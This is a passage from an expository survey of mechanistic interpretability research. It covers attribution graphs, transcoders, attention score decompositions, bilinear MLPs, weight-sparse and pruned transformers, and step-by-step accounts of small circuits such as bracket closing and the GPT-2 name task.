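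Products need another rule because multiplying each input by its slope counts the output twice. If a node computes *u* times *v*, each input gets a contribution of *uv*. Arora and colleagues halve the slopes through a product so that the contributions add up correctly. In the exclusive-or formula, *a* then contributes a − ab and *b* contributes b − ab, which add up to *f* for all four reviews. For "not bad", both contributions are 0, so the total is correct but both edges have zero weight, even though changing either word would change the answer.

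These sums are still useful because they give the reader a ranked list of what raised or lowered a node on this prompt. Following the largest entries backwards made it possible to read the Texas circuit and the attribution graphs. But the list applies only to this prompt, and it doesn't explain the steps that the method held fixed. Ameisen and colleagues say that circuit research should aim for interpretable edges valid on every input, and that their own graphs fall short.

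The most serious omission in an attribution graph is often why the model attended to one word rather than another. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally", and the labels at both ends are accurate. But it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" and not to "visiting" or "sad", which is the main thing to explain in this example.

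### Transcoders and weights that stay the same

An MLP makes it hard to find edges that hold for every input. A feature before the MLP affects a feature after it through thousands of nonlinear neurons, so the slope from one feature to the other changes with the prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a researcher finds, on one prompt, that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature. The researcher still doesn't know whether English surnames would do the same, or whether Polish surnames always do.

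Their solution is to replace each MLP with its own transcoder. Every transcoder feature has an encoder vector *e*, which determines when it is active, and a decoder vector *d*, which it adds to the output. The direct contribution of an earlier feature *s* to a later feature *t* at the same token is

zₛ · (dₛ · eₜ)

The activation *zₛ* depends on the prompt, but the product in brackets does not. If that product is 0.7, an activation of 2 contributes 1.4 and an activation of 5 contributes 3.5. A researcher can list these fixed weights for every earlier feature and see whether English surnames are among the possible causes. If attention is also held fixed, the whole graph for a given prompt is linear without approximating the nonlinear functions, as *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also found.

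The gain doesn't seem to make the nodes less readable. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features.

They also tested whether the connections alone reveal what a feature does. They picked features of GPT-2 small at random and tried to work out what activated them without reading the texts that did so. One feature received strong input from features for semicolons, years such as 1973, an opening bracket and surnames. The researchers guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the texts that activated it most strongly included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". This doesn't establish how the feature responds when one of those inputs is missing, as in a list of names and years without brackets.

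A transcoder only approximates the MLP, and its features can hurt performance. When Dunefsky and colleagues studied the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, a handful of features from one layer recovered most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th feature on their list sharply reduced it, apparently because that feature raised the scores of all years about equally.

Because all the features share the residual stream, the fixed weight between two features can be large even if they are never active in the same text. Ameisen and colleagues looked up the strongest connections of a feature that promotes names of games and found many that were hard to interpret or had no clear link to games. Weighting each connection by how often its two features are active together removed many of these, but this method also hides connections that matter. If one feature always prevents another from becoming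 active, the two are never active together, so the method treats their connection as irrelevant.

### Attention as a sum over pairs

Transcoders leave attention patterns unexplained. A head decides where to attend by computing a score for each earlier position, and the score depends on both that position (the key) and the current one (the query). Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, write the residual stream at each position as a sum of features, which turns the score into a sum over pairs:

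score = Σ qᵢ kⱼ wᵢⱼ + terms for constants and errors

Here *qᵢ* is the activation of feature *i* at the query, *kⱼ* is the activation of feature *j* at the key, and *wᵢⱼ* is how strongly the head responds to that combination. With 100 active features at each position, there are 10,000 pairs. The researchers list the largest ones and record how much each head contributes to each edge of the graph.

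For the second "Aunt", the important heads combined a general preference for names with a specific one for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from what these heads could read at "Sally", the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, and they suspect that other heads compensate when a few stop attending.

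The most informative case for labelled graphs is a yes-or-no question about a banana's colour. The model answers "Yes" when asked if a banana is yellow and "No" when asked if it is red. A "plausible properties" feature is active for "yellow", and a "discordant statements" feature for "red". Both receive strong input from the word "banana", but the features there do not differ in a way that explains the two answers. The two cases differ in which attention heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour matches it, and another when the colour doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the features these heads read at the query flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No". The researchers found no clear evidence for the mechanism they had expected, in which the model works out the banana's colour first and then compares it with the question.

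This explains the scores, but attention depends on how a score compares with others. A position that scores 2 gets 88% of the attention if the only other position scores 0, but 12% if the other scores 4. A researcher can inspect the other positions, but has to find the important ones by hand. The method also uses SAEs instead of transcoders, so its edges through MLPs again depend on the prompt.

In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found that a "correct answer" feature at "1945" guided attention to the right option. Error nodes hid most of what activated that feature, so the graph doesn't show how the model identified the answer. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, also look for the features that cause attention heads to attend where they do.

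### An MLP made of products

Another approach is to build models whose interactions are easier to write down. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, remove the nonlinear function from a gated MLP, so that each hidden unit simply multiplies two weighted sums of the input. Without constant terms, every output is then a sum over pairs of inputs, with weights that never change:

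output = Σ xᵢ xⱼ Qᵢⱼ

For 100 input features, the table *Q* has 5,050 distinct entries, which describe what the layer does to any combination of those features. The researchers simplify the table by splitting it into eigenvectors, directions that contribute independently. Each contributes λ(v · x)², where *v* is the direction and λ sets the size and sign.

Exclusive-or fits this form. Since *a* and *b* are 0 or 1, each equals its own square, so f = a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)². A single direction, *a* minus *b*, is enough to compute it. Pearce and colleagues see the same pattern in image models, where an eigenvector responds strongly to its positive region or its negative region but not to both together.

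One test of the method used a rule that was already known. A small network had to answer "true" if an image resembled one particular handwritten 1 or its inverse, with light and dark swapped. One eigenvector was enough for the task, and it matched the target digit. Squaring an image's match with this eigenvector gives a high value for both the digit and its inverse, so the rule can be read from the weights without any test images.

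In a six-layer language model trained on simple stories, researchers found a circuit that reverses sentiment after words such as "not". For one of its output features, the largest interactions were between negation words and negative sentiment, while neither kind of input interacted much with itself. The feature therefore depends on both being present, like an AND gate. An approximation using two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, so it explained less than half of the variance. The researchers say they cherry-picked this example. In larger models, two-eigenvector approximations had correlations above 0.75 for most features they examined, measured only on inputs where the feature was active.

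Bilinear models perform slightly worse than the gated models in common use, and the method doesn't apply to models with other kinds of MLP. The method also needs meaningful output features, which usually come from an SAE. Each table describes only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row can multiply four inputs together, so a complete table for both would be far larger.

### When the strength of a feature matters

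An on/off label can be accurate and still omit most of the information. In the greater-than task, Dunefsky and colleagues found features that respond to years in a certain range and raise the scores of later years. The features' activations varied across the 100 possible start years, so knowing only that such a feature is active isn't enough to predict the output. The number of possible rules also grows quickly. Two inputs with ten levels each have 100 combinations, which allow 2¹⁰⁰ rules for an on/off output. Ameisen and colleagues say their own labels are typically much too coarse to explain how strongly a feature is active.

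Networks that learn modular addition are an extreme case. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies small transformers that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. The network represents a number *a* as a point on a circle, (cos ka, sin ka), where *k* is a multiple of 2π/59. These coordinates are almost never zero, so only their values matter, not whether they are "on".

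Earlier researchers had described the MLP's inputs and outputs. The layers before it average the points for *a* and *b*, which gives a point at the angle k(a + b)/2. The output needs the angle k(a + b), so the MLP has to double the angle. One group had confirmed the doubling by running every input, but nobody had explained how the neurons do it.

Yip and colleagues found that most neurons work mainly with one value of *k*, and that each has its own angle φ. The neuron's activation depends on φ and its effect on the output depends on 2φ. Write θ for k(a + b)/2 and *c* for a possible answer. Adding up the neurons then approximates the area under a curve:

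∫ ReLU[cos(θ + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs over all angles from −π to π, and each neuron supplies one narrow rectangle of the area. The result is largest when *c* is the right answer, since the cosine is then 1. The MLP has 512 neurons, and a picture of all their connections would be unreadable. The account is short because a formula describes what the neurons do together, and it required no pruning.

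In the main model, the approximation differed from the exact integral by 3% to 5%. Yip and colleagues also used the weights to derive an upper limit on the error of between 48% and 70%, without running the model on all 3,481 pairs of numbers. Any limit below 100% means that the explanation accounts for something real, but these limits are far above the measured error. The researchers say this is because they don't fully understand how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

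They trained 151 models. In 100 of them, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and its output. Across those models, the measured errors were below 10% in 82% of the cases they checked, where a case is one frequency in one model.

The neurons' labels led to a further discrepancy. Averaging two points on a circle gives a shorter vector when they are far apart, so the model should be less sure of its answer for some pairs of numbers. However, a formula that includes this weakness explained 86% of the variation in the model's output scores, while one without it explained 98%. This is because each neuron also has a small component at twice its main frequency, which strengthens the right answer where the main component is weak. Labelling neurons by their main frequency alone leaves out this correction, even though that frequency accounts for more than 96% of the variation in the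 input for most neurons.

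## Whether training with few weights brings readable circuits

Researchers trained the models in earlier sections only to predict well, then looked for small circuits in them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead cut the number of weights during training, so the finished models have very few connections. If sparsity ever makes circuits understandable, it should do so in these models, because every part of them had to work with few connections.

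### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2 that learn to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers keep the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they keep starts at 100% and falls gradually over the first half of training (the first 80% for the largest, sparsest models). In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again, because the next step still updates it and the researchers keep it if it is then among the largest in its matrix. They also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each node location to be nonzero.

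A neuron that reads from only a few places in the residual stream can't easily use a concept that the model has spread over hundreds of them. The researchers therefore expected the model to store each concept in a few places and to use few neurons for it.

The researchers tested this on 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to remember whether a variable is a set or a string, which determines whether `.add` or `+=` comes next. For each task, they learned a mask over the nodes and replaced every deleted node's activation with its average over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. Guessing between the two continuations would give a loss of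 0.69.

The nodes are as small as the architecture allows: single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single coordinates that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. The circuits had, on average, about 16 times fewer edges than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss, and the ratio was similar for other target losses. The average is a geometric mean, which limits the influence of very large circuits. For example, two circuits with 10 and 1,000 edges average 100 edges instead of 505. When the researchers ablated only the circuit and left the rest of the network intact, performance on the task collapsed.

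### What the small circuits cost

Zeroing more weights in a model of fixed size makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions. Longer training improves the predictions but generally makes the circuits larger. The researchers have not yet kept models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

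These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers. On an Nvidia H100, the units that do this perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Sparse models can't use those units efficiently because their nonzero weights are scattered. Better software could recover some of the lost speed, but the researchers don't expect sparse models ever to be as efficient as dense ones.

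They therefore also tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with a set of "bridges", which translate activations between the two models at each layer. In one test, they changed a node in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. The researchers call these results preliminary.

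One of their experiments supports their warning that circuit size is only a proxy. They restricted every node in a circuit to two values, on and off, and measured how much worse the circuit performed. If it performs about as well as before, a description of when each node is on covers everything the circuit uses. The results were noisy, but models with more nonzero weights generally lost less performance, while models with fewer had smaller circuits. The setting with the smallest circuits therefore did not have the simplest nodes. One possible reason is that a model with few connections has to carry more information in the strength of each signal. Some nodes with more than two values are still easy to describe, such as one with separate levels for code outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

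Other nodes remain polysemantic. In the circuits for harder tasks, concepts are often spread over several nodes that also serve other functions, though much less so than in dense models. The researchers suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models are still too narrow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, acknowledges that large parts of the models' computation remain uninterpreted.

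It is also easy to overstate what a node in these models detects. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) searched one of OpenAI's released sparse models for units that are active for particular Python constructs, such as a `break` statement. Some of these units might respond only to the word "break", so Wilam also ran code with the word in a comment, a string or a variable name. Among the most active units in one of the later layers, 62.5% of those for simple statements such as `break` and `import` did not respond to the word alone, but all of those for built-in names such as `print` did. Wilam did not ablate any units or compare the model with a dense one, so it is unclear whether the model relies on these units and whether sparse training produced them.

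### Describing one weight at a time

Circuit searches start from a task, but a node or weight that looks simple on one task may do something else on other text. When a model has few nonzero weights, a researcher can instead examine when each one matters across all the text the model processes. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for samples of nonzero MLP weights from four models: OpenAI's sparse Python model, a sparse and a dense model with the same architecture that Jacob Drori trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M.

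Researchers set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and showed the passages containing them to a language model. The language model wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess at when the weight matters. For one weight in OpenAI's model, the best function returned true whenever the current token was "import" or "from".

To score a function, the researchers restore the weight only where the function returns true and measure how much of the damage this repairs:

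recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight partly restored − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They then restore the weight only where the function returns false to get a second number, the inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. Restoring it where the function is true lowers the loss to 2.001, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it where the function is false lowers the loss only to 2.009, so the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse, here 0.9, and a weight passes if it scores at least 0.75. The function may return true for at most half of all tokens, because one that always returned true would get a perfect score. A function that chose half of the tokens at random would score about 0.5.

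The researchers picked the best function on one sample of text and tested it on others. In the stricter version, a weight had to pass reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Weights | Passed on one new sample | Passed reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Python model | Sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model | Sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model | Dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
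| Pythia-70M | Dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. An earlier abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gave 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for dense ones, which are the rates for one new sample. Sparse models do better in every version. In Drori's pair, which is the fairest comparison, the sparse model's rate was about twice the dense model's on one sample and six times as high on ten.

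Part of the gap could arise because a dense model spreads its computation across far more weights, so removing one changes little and the effect is hard to tell from noise. But the sparse models also had higher rates when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with effects of similar size. Among the weights with the largest effects, about a quarter of those in sparse models passed the strict test.

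The researchers add that zero weights need no explanation, so the great majority of a sparse model's parameters are already explained. This is true but doesn't help a reader much. If 99% of the weights are zero and 15% of the rest pass, 99.15% of all weights are explained, but 85% of the nonzero weights are not.

Some weights fail because the functions are too simple. One weight in OpenAI's model helps keep a string open until its closing quote. It scored −0.98 when functions could look only at the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back eight tokens. A function also can't easily express an idea such as "this word refers to a person". The choice of language model also changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same.

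A function that passes predicts when a weight matters, but not what the weight does. Explaining single weights also gives the reader more to read. A neuron in Drori's sparse model looks like a detector for speech verbs such as "whispered". It has 86 nonzero input weights, and the 20 with the strongest effects fall into five groups. One group raises the neuron's activation on speech verbs, and another lowers it on "thought" and "believed". The weights help explain why the activation stays low on those words, which the label "speech verbs" doesn't, but they give the reader dozens of smaller facts in place of one label.

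### Few active neurons instead of few weights

Training with few weights mainly reduces the number of connections. Limiting how many neurons can be active at once may be a better way to get nodes that each have one clear meaning. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model with dense weights on children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, and only the eight most active keep their values on any token.

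In a detection test on 100 neurons, a language model judging by their descriptions was right 87% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It was right 61% of the time for neurons from a dense model with the same loss, and 67% for neurons from a dense model with as many neurons, so the extra neurons account for only a small part of the gain. The circuits were also small. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to give the correct next word at least 95% of its probability in the full model, and the median was 12 neurons. Each of these circuits explains one prediction, whereas OpenAI's circuits have to work for a whole task.

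Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP to copy one of the sparse ones. Each neuron in the copy combined about 150 of the original neurons. The copy computes roughly the same function, but its neurons are much harder to name, as the superposition hypothesis predicts for a network with too few neurons.

Sparse weights and sparse activations can conflict. In OpenAI's models, a mild limit on activations helped, but a strict one worsened the tradeoff between prediction quality and circuit size.

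### Pruning a vision transformer

Deleting most of a finished model's weights takes far less compute than training a model with few weights from the start. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) tested whether this also leads to simpler circuits. The main model was DeiT-III, a vision transformer that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. It processes patches of an image much as a language model processes tokens.

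Zhang mostly used a pruning method called Wanda. For each neuron, it removes the inputs whose weight times typical activation is smallest. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights and then trained the model further to recover its accuracy. Accuracy was 83.7% for the original model, 80.4% with 70% of the weights removed, and 61.5% with 90% removed.

The pruned model looks much better organised when judged by its weights. Zhang split the units of each MLP into 12 groups with strong connections inside each group, then calculated how much connection strength ran between groups. The modularity gap is the difference between this amount and the amount in copies with the same weights in random positions. This gap doubled at 70% sparsity and nearly quadrupled at 90%.

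Zhang then extracted circuits for 100 classes, such as the American alligator. Each circuit had to reproduce the model's own decision about whether an image belongs to the class. The search used learned masks, as at OpenAI, over 74,160 nodes. To make the comparison fair, Zhang trimmed the circuits for each class until they matched their own models equally well, using a measure called Cohen's kappa:

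κ = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If a circuit and its model agree on 90% of images and chance would give 60%, κ is 0.75. Correcting for chance matters because a heavily pruned model rarely predicts some classes, so a circuit that always outputs "no" for those classes would agree with it most of the time.

| Measure | Dense | 70% removed | 90% removed |
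|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Nodes in a circuit, as a share of all nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Weights in a circuit, as a share of those left in the model | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |

The pruned circuits have fewer weights than the dense ones only because the whole model does. They have about 3 times fewer when 70% of the model's weights are deleted and 9 times fewer when 90% are. Deleting the same shares evenly across the model would leave any fixed set of nodes with 3.3 and 10 times fewer. A dense circuit has about 11,100 nodes, and the four pruned versions that Zhang compared needed roughly 420 to 620 more.

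A pruned model has fewer weights than the original and has also had extra training. To separate their effects, Zhang gave a copy of the dense model the same extra training without pruning it. The extra training alone enlarged the circuits by 0.24 percentage points of all nodes, and pruning added another 0.58.

The control matters even more for single neurons. Zhang scored how well the most important neurons for a class separated it from the other classes, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. The dense model scored 0.853, the unpruned copy 0.773 and the 70% version 0.791, so the extra training caused the drop and pruning offset a little of it. Without the unpruned copy, the drop would have looked like damage from pruning.

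Zhang pruned the model to 70% without any recovery training, then put back only the deleted weights inside one class's dense circuit. Across the 100 classes, this undid 93% of the damage, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere undid at most 42%. Accuracy on alligators, for example, fell from 92% to 48% after pruning and returned to 92% when the circuit's weights were restored. The circuit does locate what the class depends on, but it has about 11,000 nodes, too many for anyone to read.

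The small increase in circuit size is less certain than the absence of a clear decrease. Pruned models are more fragile than the dense model, which keeps 76% of its accuracy when a random tenth of its nodes are replaced with their averages. The 70% version keeps about half and the 90% version almost none. Averaging may therefore make pruned models seem to need more nodes than they do. When Zhang instead inserted activations from other images, the circuits at 70% were still larger than the dense ones, but there was no clear difference at 90%. The result also depends on preventing the model's normalisation steps from amplifying the remaining nodes. Without that precaution, the pruned circuits looked slightly smaller, but the difference was not statistically clear.

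### What could explain the split

Zhang favours the obvious explanation, which is timing. Training with few weights can organise the computation around them, while pruning removes connections from a computation that formed without that limit. But sparsity added after the initial training can also produce small circuits. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained finished models further to use sparser attention while keeping their original loss. Circuits that explained most of the behaviour became orders of magnitude smaller, although the paper warns against treating them as complete explanations.

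Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced a trained model's weight matrix with the product of two sparse ones, which creates a new layer of units between its inputs and outputs. For example, if each of 100 outputs is the sum of the same 100 inputs, the matrix has 10,000 nonzero weights, and deleting any of them changes the result. A single new unit that adds up the inputs and passes the sum to every output does the same job with 200 weights. Real matrices don't simplify so neatly, but in GPT-2 and several Qwen models the new units gave circuits with fewer units and edges than other methods whose replacements were equally accurate. Exact factorisations with dense connections did not bring the same advantage.

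| Study | How the model became sparse | Models | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* | Weights cut back gradually during training | Python code | About 16 times fewer edges than dense |
| *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* | Further training for sparse attention | Language | Orders of magnitude smaller than dense |
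| Yan and colleagues | Weights rewritten as sparse factors | Language | Fewer units and edges than other replacements |
| Zhang | Weights deleted, then recovery training | Vision | 3 to 9 times fewer weights than dense, slightly more nodes |

In the first three cases, the model or its units could change to suit the sparse connections. Zhang's recovery training also adjusted the remaining weights, but it rewarded only accuracy, and the deleted connections could not come back. These differences may matter more than whether sparsity comes early or late.

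Some of the disagreement comes from counting different things. OpenAI's 16-fold reduction is in edges, and Zhang's circuits also shrink when counted in weights. If 20 nodes in a dense model all feed into the same 20 others, the circuit has 400 edges. A circuit with a sixteenth as many has 25, which could connect as few as 10 nodes or as many as 50. A circuit with fewer edges therefore doesn't necessarily have fewer nodes to label. OpenAI's circuit for closing strings has only 12 nodes, but the researchers picked it because it looked simple.

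The models also differ in how sparse they are. After 90% pruning, a hidden neuron in DeiT-III is still connected to about 77 of its 768 inputs. OpenAI describes neurons with only a few dozen connections in total, in models that can be made wider to compensate. A pruned model keeps its original width, so it has no spare neurons to take over some of a polysemantic neuron's functions. OpenAI also compares models with equal pretraining loss, while Zhang's 90% pruned model is much less accurate than the original.

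The task may matter as much as the number of weights. A short rule determines which quotation mark closes a string, so a small circuit can carry it out. There may be no short rule for telling a photograph of an alligator from photographs of 999 other things, however few weights the model has.

Zhang proposes training the same vision architecture from scratch with sparse weights, which would separate the effect of training from that of the image task. Researchers could address the same question with code instead of images by pruning a dense Python model and running it on OpenAI's 20 tasks, as long as they counted both nodes and edges.

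## From a labelled graph to a stated algorithm

For three of its 20 coding tasks, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* goes beyond counting edges and describes step by step what the circuit does. Anyone who knows Python can guess that a model trained on code will usually close a string with the right quotation mark, so a better test of such a description is whether it predicts mistakes on new inputs, especially mistakes that someone who knew only the task wouldn't expect.

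### A circuit that averages brackets

In one of the three tasks, the model has to close a list. A flat list such as `[1, 2` needs `]`, and a nested list such as `[[1, 2` needs `]]`. The circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges and works in three steps.

The circuit first detects opening brackets, producing a signal that is on at every opening bracket and off elsewhere. An attention head in layer 2 averages this signal by attending evenly to all the tokens so far, and writes the average to the residual stream. The researchers labelled this average "list depth". A head in layer 4 then turns the average into a yes-or-no decision. This head has an attention sink, a fixed place that receives its attention when nothing else scores highly. The sink receives nearly all the attention in a flat list, but in a nested list the average is high enough to outweigh the sink, and the head raises the score of `]]`.

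The whole procedure fits into a few lines:

```
average = opening_brackets_so_far / tokens_so_far
if average > threshold:
    output "]]"
else:
    output "]"
```

The table applies it to four made-up cases, with a threshold of 0.15.

| Code so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Procedure's output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | `]` | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | `]]` | `]]` |
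| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list after a comment with three stray brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.2 | `]]` | `]` |

The third case fails because the head takes an average, and the extra tokens dilute it. A reader who knew only the label "list depth" wouldn't expect this, since a list is just as deeply nested after 40 tokens as after 10.

The researchers predicted both kinds of failure from the circuit and then found them. Stray opening brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with `]]`. Long nested lists made it output a single `]`, even when the researchers ran the whole model instead of the pruned circuit. These errors followed the strength of the "list depth" signal. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may be averaging too, but they could also be making the same mistake for a different reason.

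The account leaves a lot out. In a few places the researchers merged nodes that seemed redundant and rescaled the result, which they warn can hide superposition. The circuit's channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network. The researchers also left 59 neurons and attention channels out of the description, which add another 1,217 edges. The procedure explains how the model closes these lists, but not what the same parts do in other code.

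### Closing strings and tracking a variable

The circuit for closing strings is larger, with 12 nodes and 9 edges, but the researchers are more confident about it. One neuron in the first layer is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string is about to end, a head in layer 10 uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

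These parts have 41 edges, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Because so few are left over, the researchers think someone could work out this circuit without starting from the task. They doubt this for the bracket circuit, which has fewer nodes and edges but far more connections to everything else. Some but not all of the nodes in the string circuit have a single meaning across all the training text.

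The researchers understand the third circuit only in part. It tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. Where the code assigns the value, one head copies the name `current` onto the token for the value, which is `set()` or `""`. When the name appears again, a second head attends to a token that carries the same name and copies the value's type from it. The two heads use seven channels, with 100 edges to the rest of the network.

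This procedure is usable, but it has gaps. If the code first sets `current` to a set and later to a string, both values carry the name, and the two steps don't determine which one the second head will use. A reader would need to know more about how that head divides its attention.

Each circuit took about a day of work, which included removing leftover nodes by hand and changing activations to check the descriptions. A typical circuit would probably take longer, because these three looked simple from the start.

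### A short procedure carried out by heads with other jobs

The name circuit in GPT-2 small is the opposite case. It finds the names, drops any that occurs twice and outputs the one that remains. This procedure is short, but the heads that carry it out are not specialised for this task.

In the sentence about Mary and John, some heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John", and others attend to the word after the first "John". Both kinds signal that the name is repeated. Another group carries this signal to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-copying heads attend less to "John".

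The signal is mostly a position. Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the repeat-detecting heads with outputs from sentences with different position information. This produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference that they got by altering the next group of heads directly. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position produced less than 8% of that drop. The step "drop the repeated name" therefore largely means avoiding the position where that name first occurred.

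The heads that look at the word after the first "John" are induction heads, already known from other work. They normally help continue repeated text. If "Harry Potter" has appeared and "Harry" comes up again, they raise the score of "Potter". In this circuit their output serves as a pointer instead, so a reader couldn't learn what they contribute from the usual description, although it is correct elsewhere.

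*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a larger GPT-2 model uses largely the same heads for a task about names and a task about the colours of objects. The copying heads and induction heads do similar work in both. The heads that should steer the copying heads are also active in the colour task, but their signal is noisy and doesn't help. Making these heads act more as they do in the name task greatly improved accuracy. A label such as "copies the right name" is therefore too narrow for the copying heads, while "copies the token it attends to" would hold in both tasks.

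The name circuit may also be an unusually favourable example. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) treats it as the closest thing to a known answer in a realistic language model, because researchers found it by hand and described its heads by position, role and group. The paper warns that other tasks may not divide so neatly. It also shows that the results depended heavily on using reference sentences with three unrelated names. With another common kind of corrupted prompt, the usual measure of importance would leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including one that otherwise ranks second. Those heads have almost no effect except in combination with others.

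### What later work revised

The three steps can't explain why GPT-2 small still gets most sentences right when both names occur twice. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the model on such sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They mentioned Mary a second time, for example by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. The average logit difference was 2.12, which gives "Mary" about 89% of the probability that the two names share.

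They then added another sentence about Mary, so that her name occurred three times and John's twice. If the procedure drops the most repeated name, it should now output "John". The model still scored "Mary" higher, by 1.23.

Nainani and colleagues also searched for new circuits on these sentences. The new circuits contained every node of the original, with edge overlaps of 92% and 85%, and added only edges from the extra words. The graph had hardly changed, yet the stated procedure no longer predicted the answer. This is partly because one of the steering heads divides its attention between the repeated "Mary" and the repeated "John". That split helps explain the model's lower confidence, but not why it still ranks "Mary" above "John".

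The procedure may also differ between sentences of the original kind. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt and grouped the circuits by similarity. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, depending on whether the right name came first or second. In Pythia-160M, the groups depended on the wording of the sentence instead.

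In GPT-2 small, the difference appears at one of the main name-copying heads. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and the copying head responds to that mark. When the right name comes first, it can't be the second item, so the same head relies on vaguer signals about parallel structure. This fits the earlier finding that the circuit mostly transmits positions.

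A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In GPT-2 small, only 63% of the signals had a description that worked better on texts that activate the signal than on random texts. The method also doesn't trace what causes an MLP to produce a signal. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that one procedure covers even this small task.

### One task and several mechanisms

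An ordinary circuit search can't settle that doubt, because it averages over all the prompts and returns one graph. To show what this can hide, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, deliberately mixed two tasks. One was addition, and the other was naming the object in a particular box after a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C".

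In Llama 3.1 8B, the two tasks have different circuits. The addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on the box task. A single search on an equal mixture of prompts from both tasks found a circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task. The second score is slightly higher than that of the circuit found for the box task alone. Of the combined circuit's edges, 28% appeared in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit and 2% in neither. A reader could not tell from the scores that the graph combines two mechanisms, and anyone who tried to state one algorithm for it would fail.

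The researchers then made variants of single tasks, for example by using three people instead of two in the name task. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on other variants, using 136 pairs in three models.

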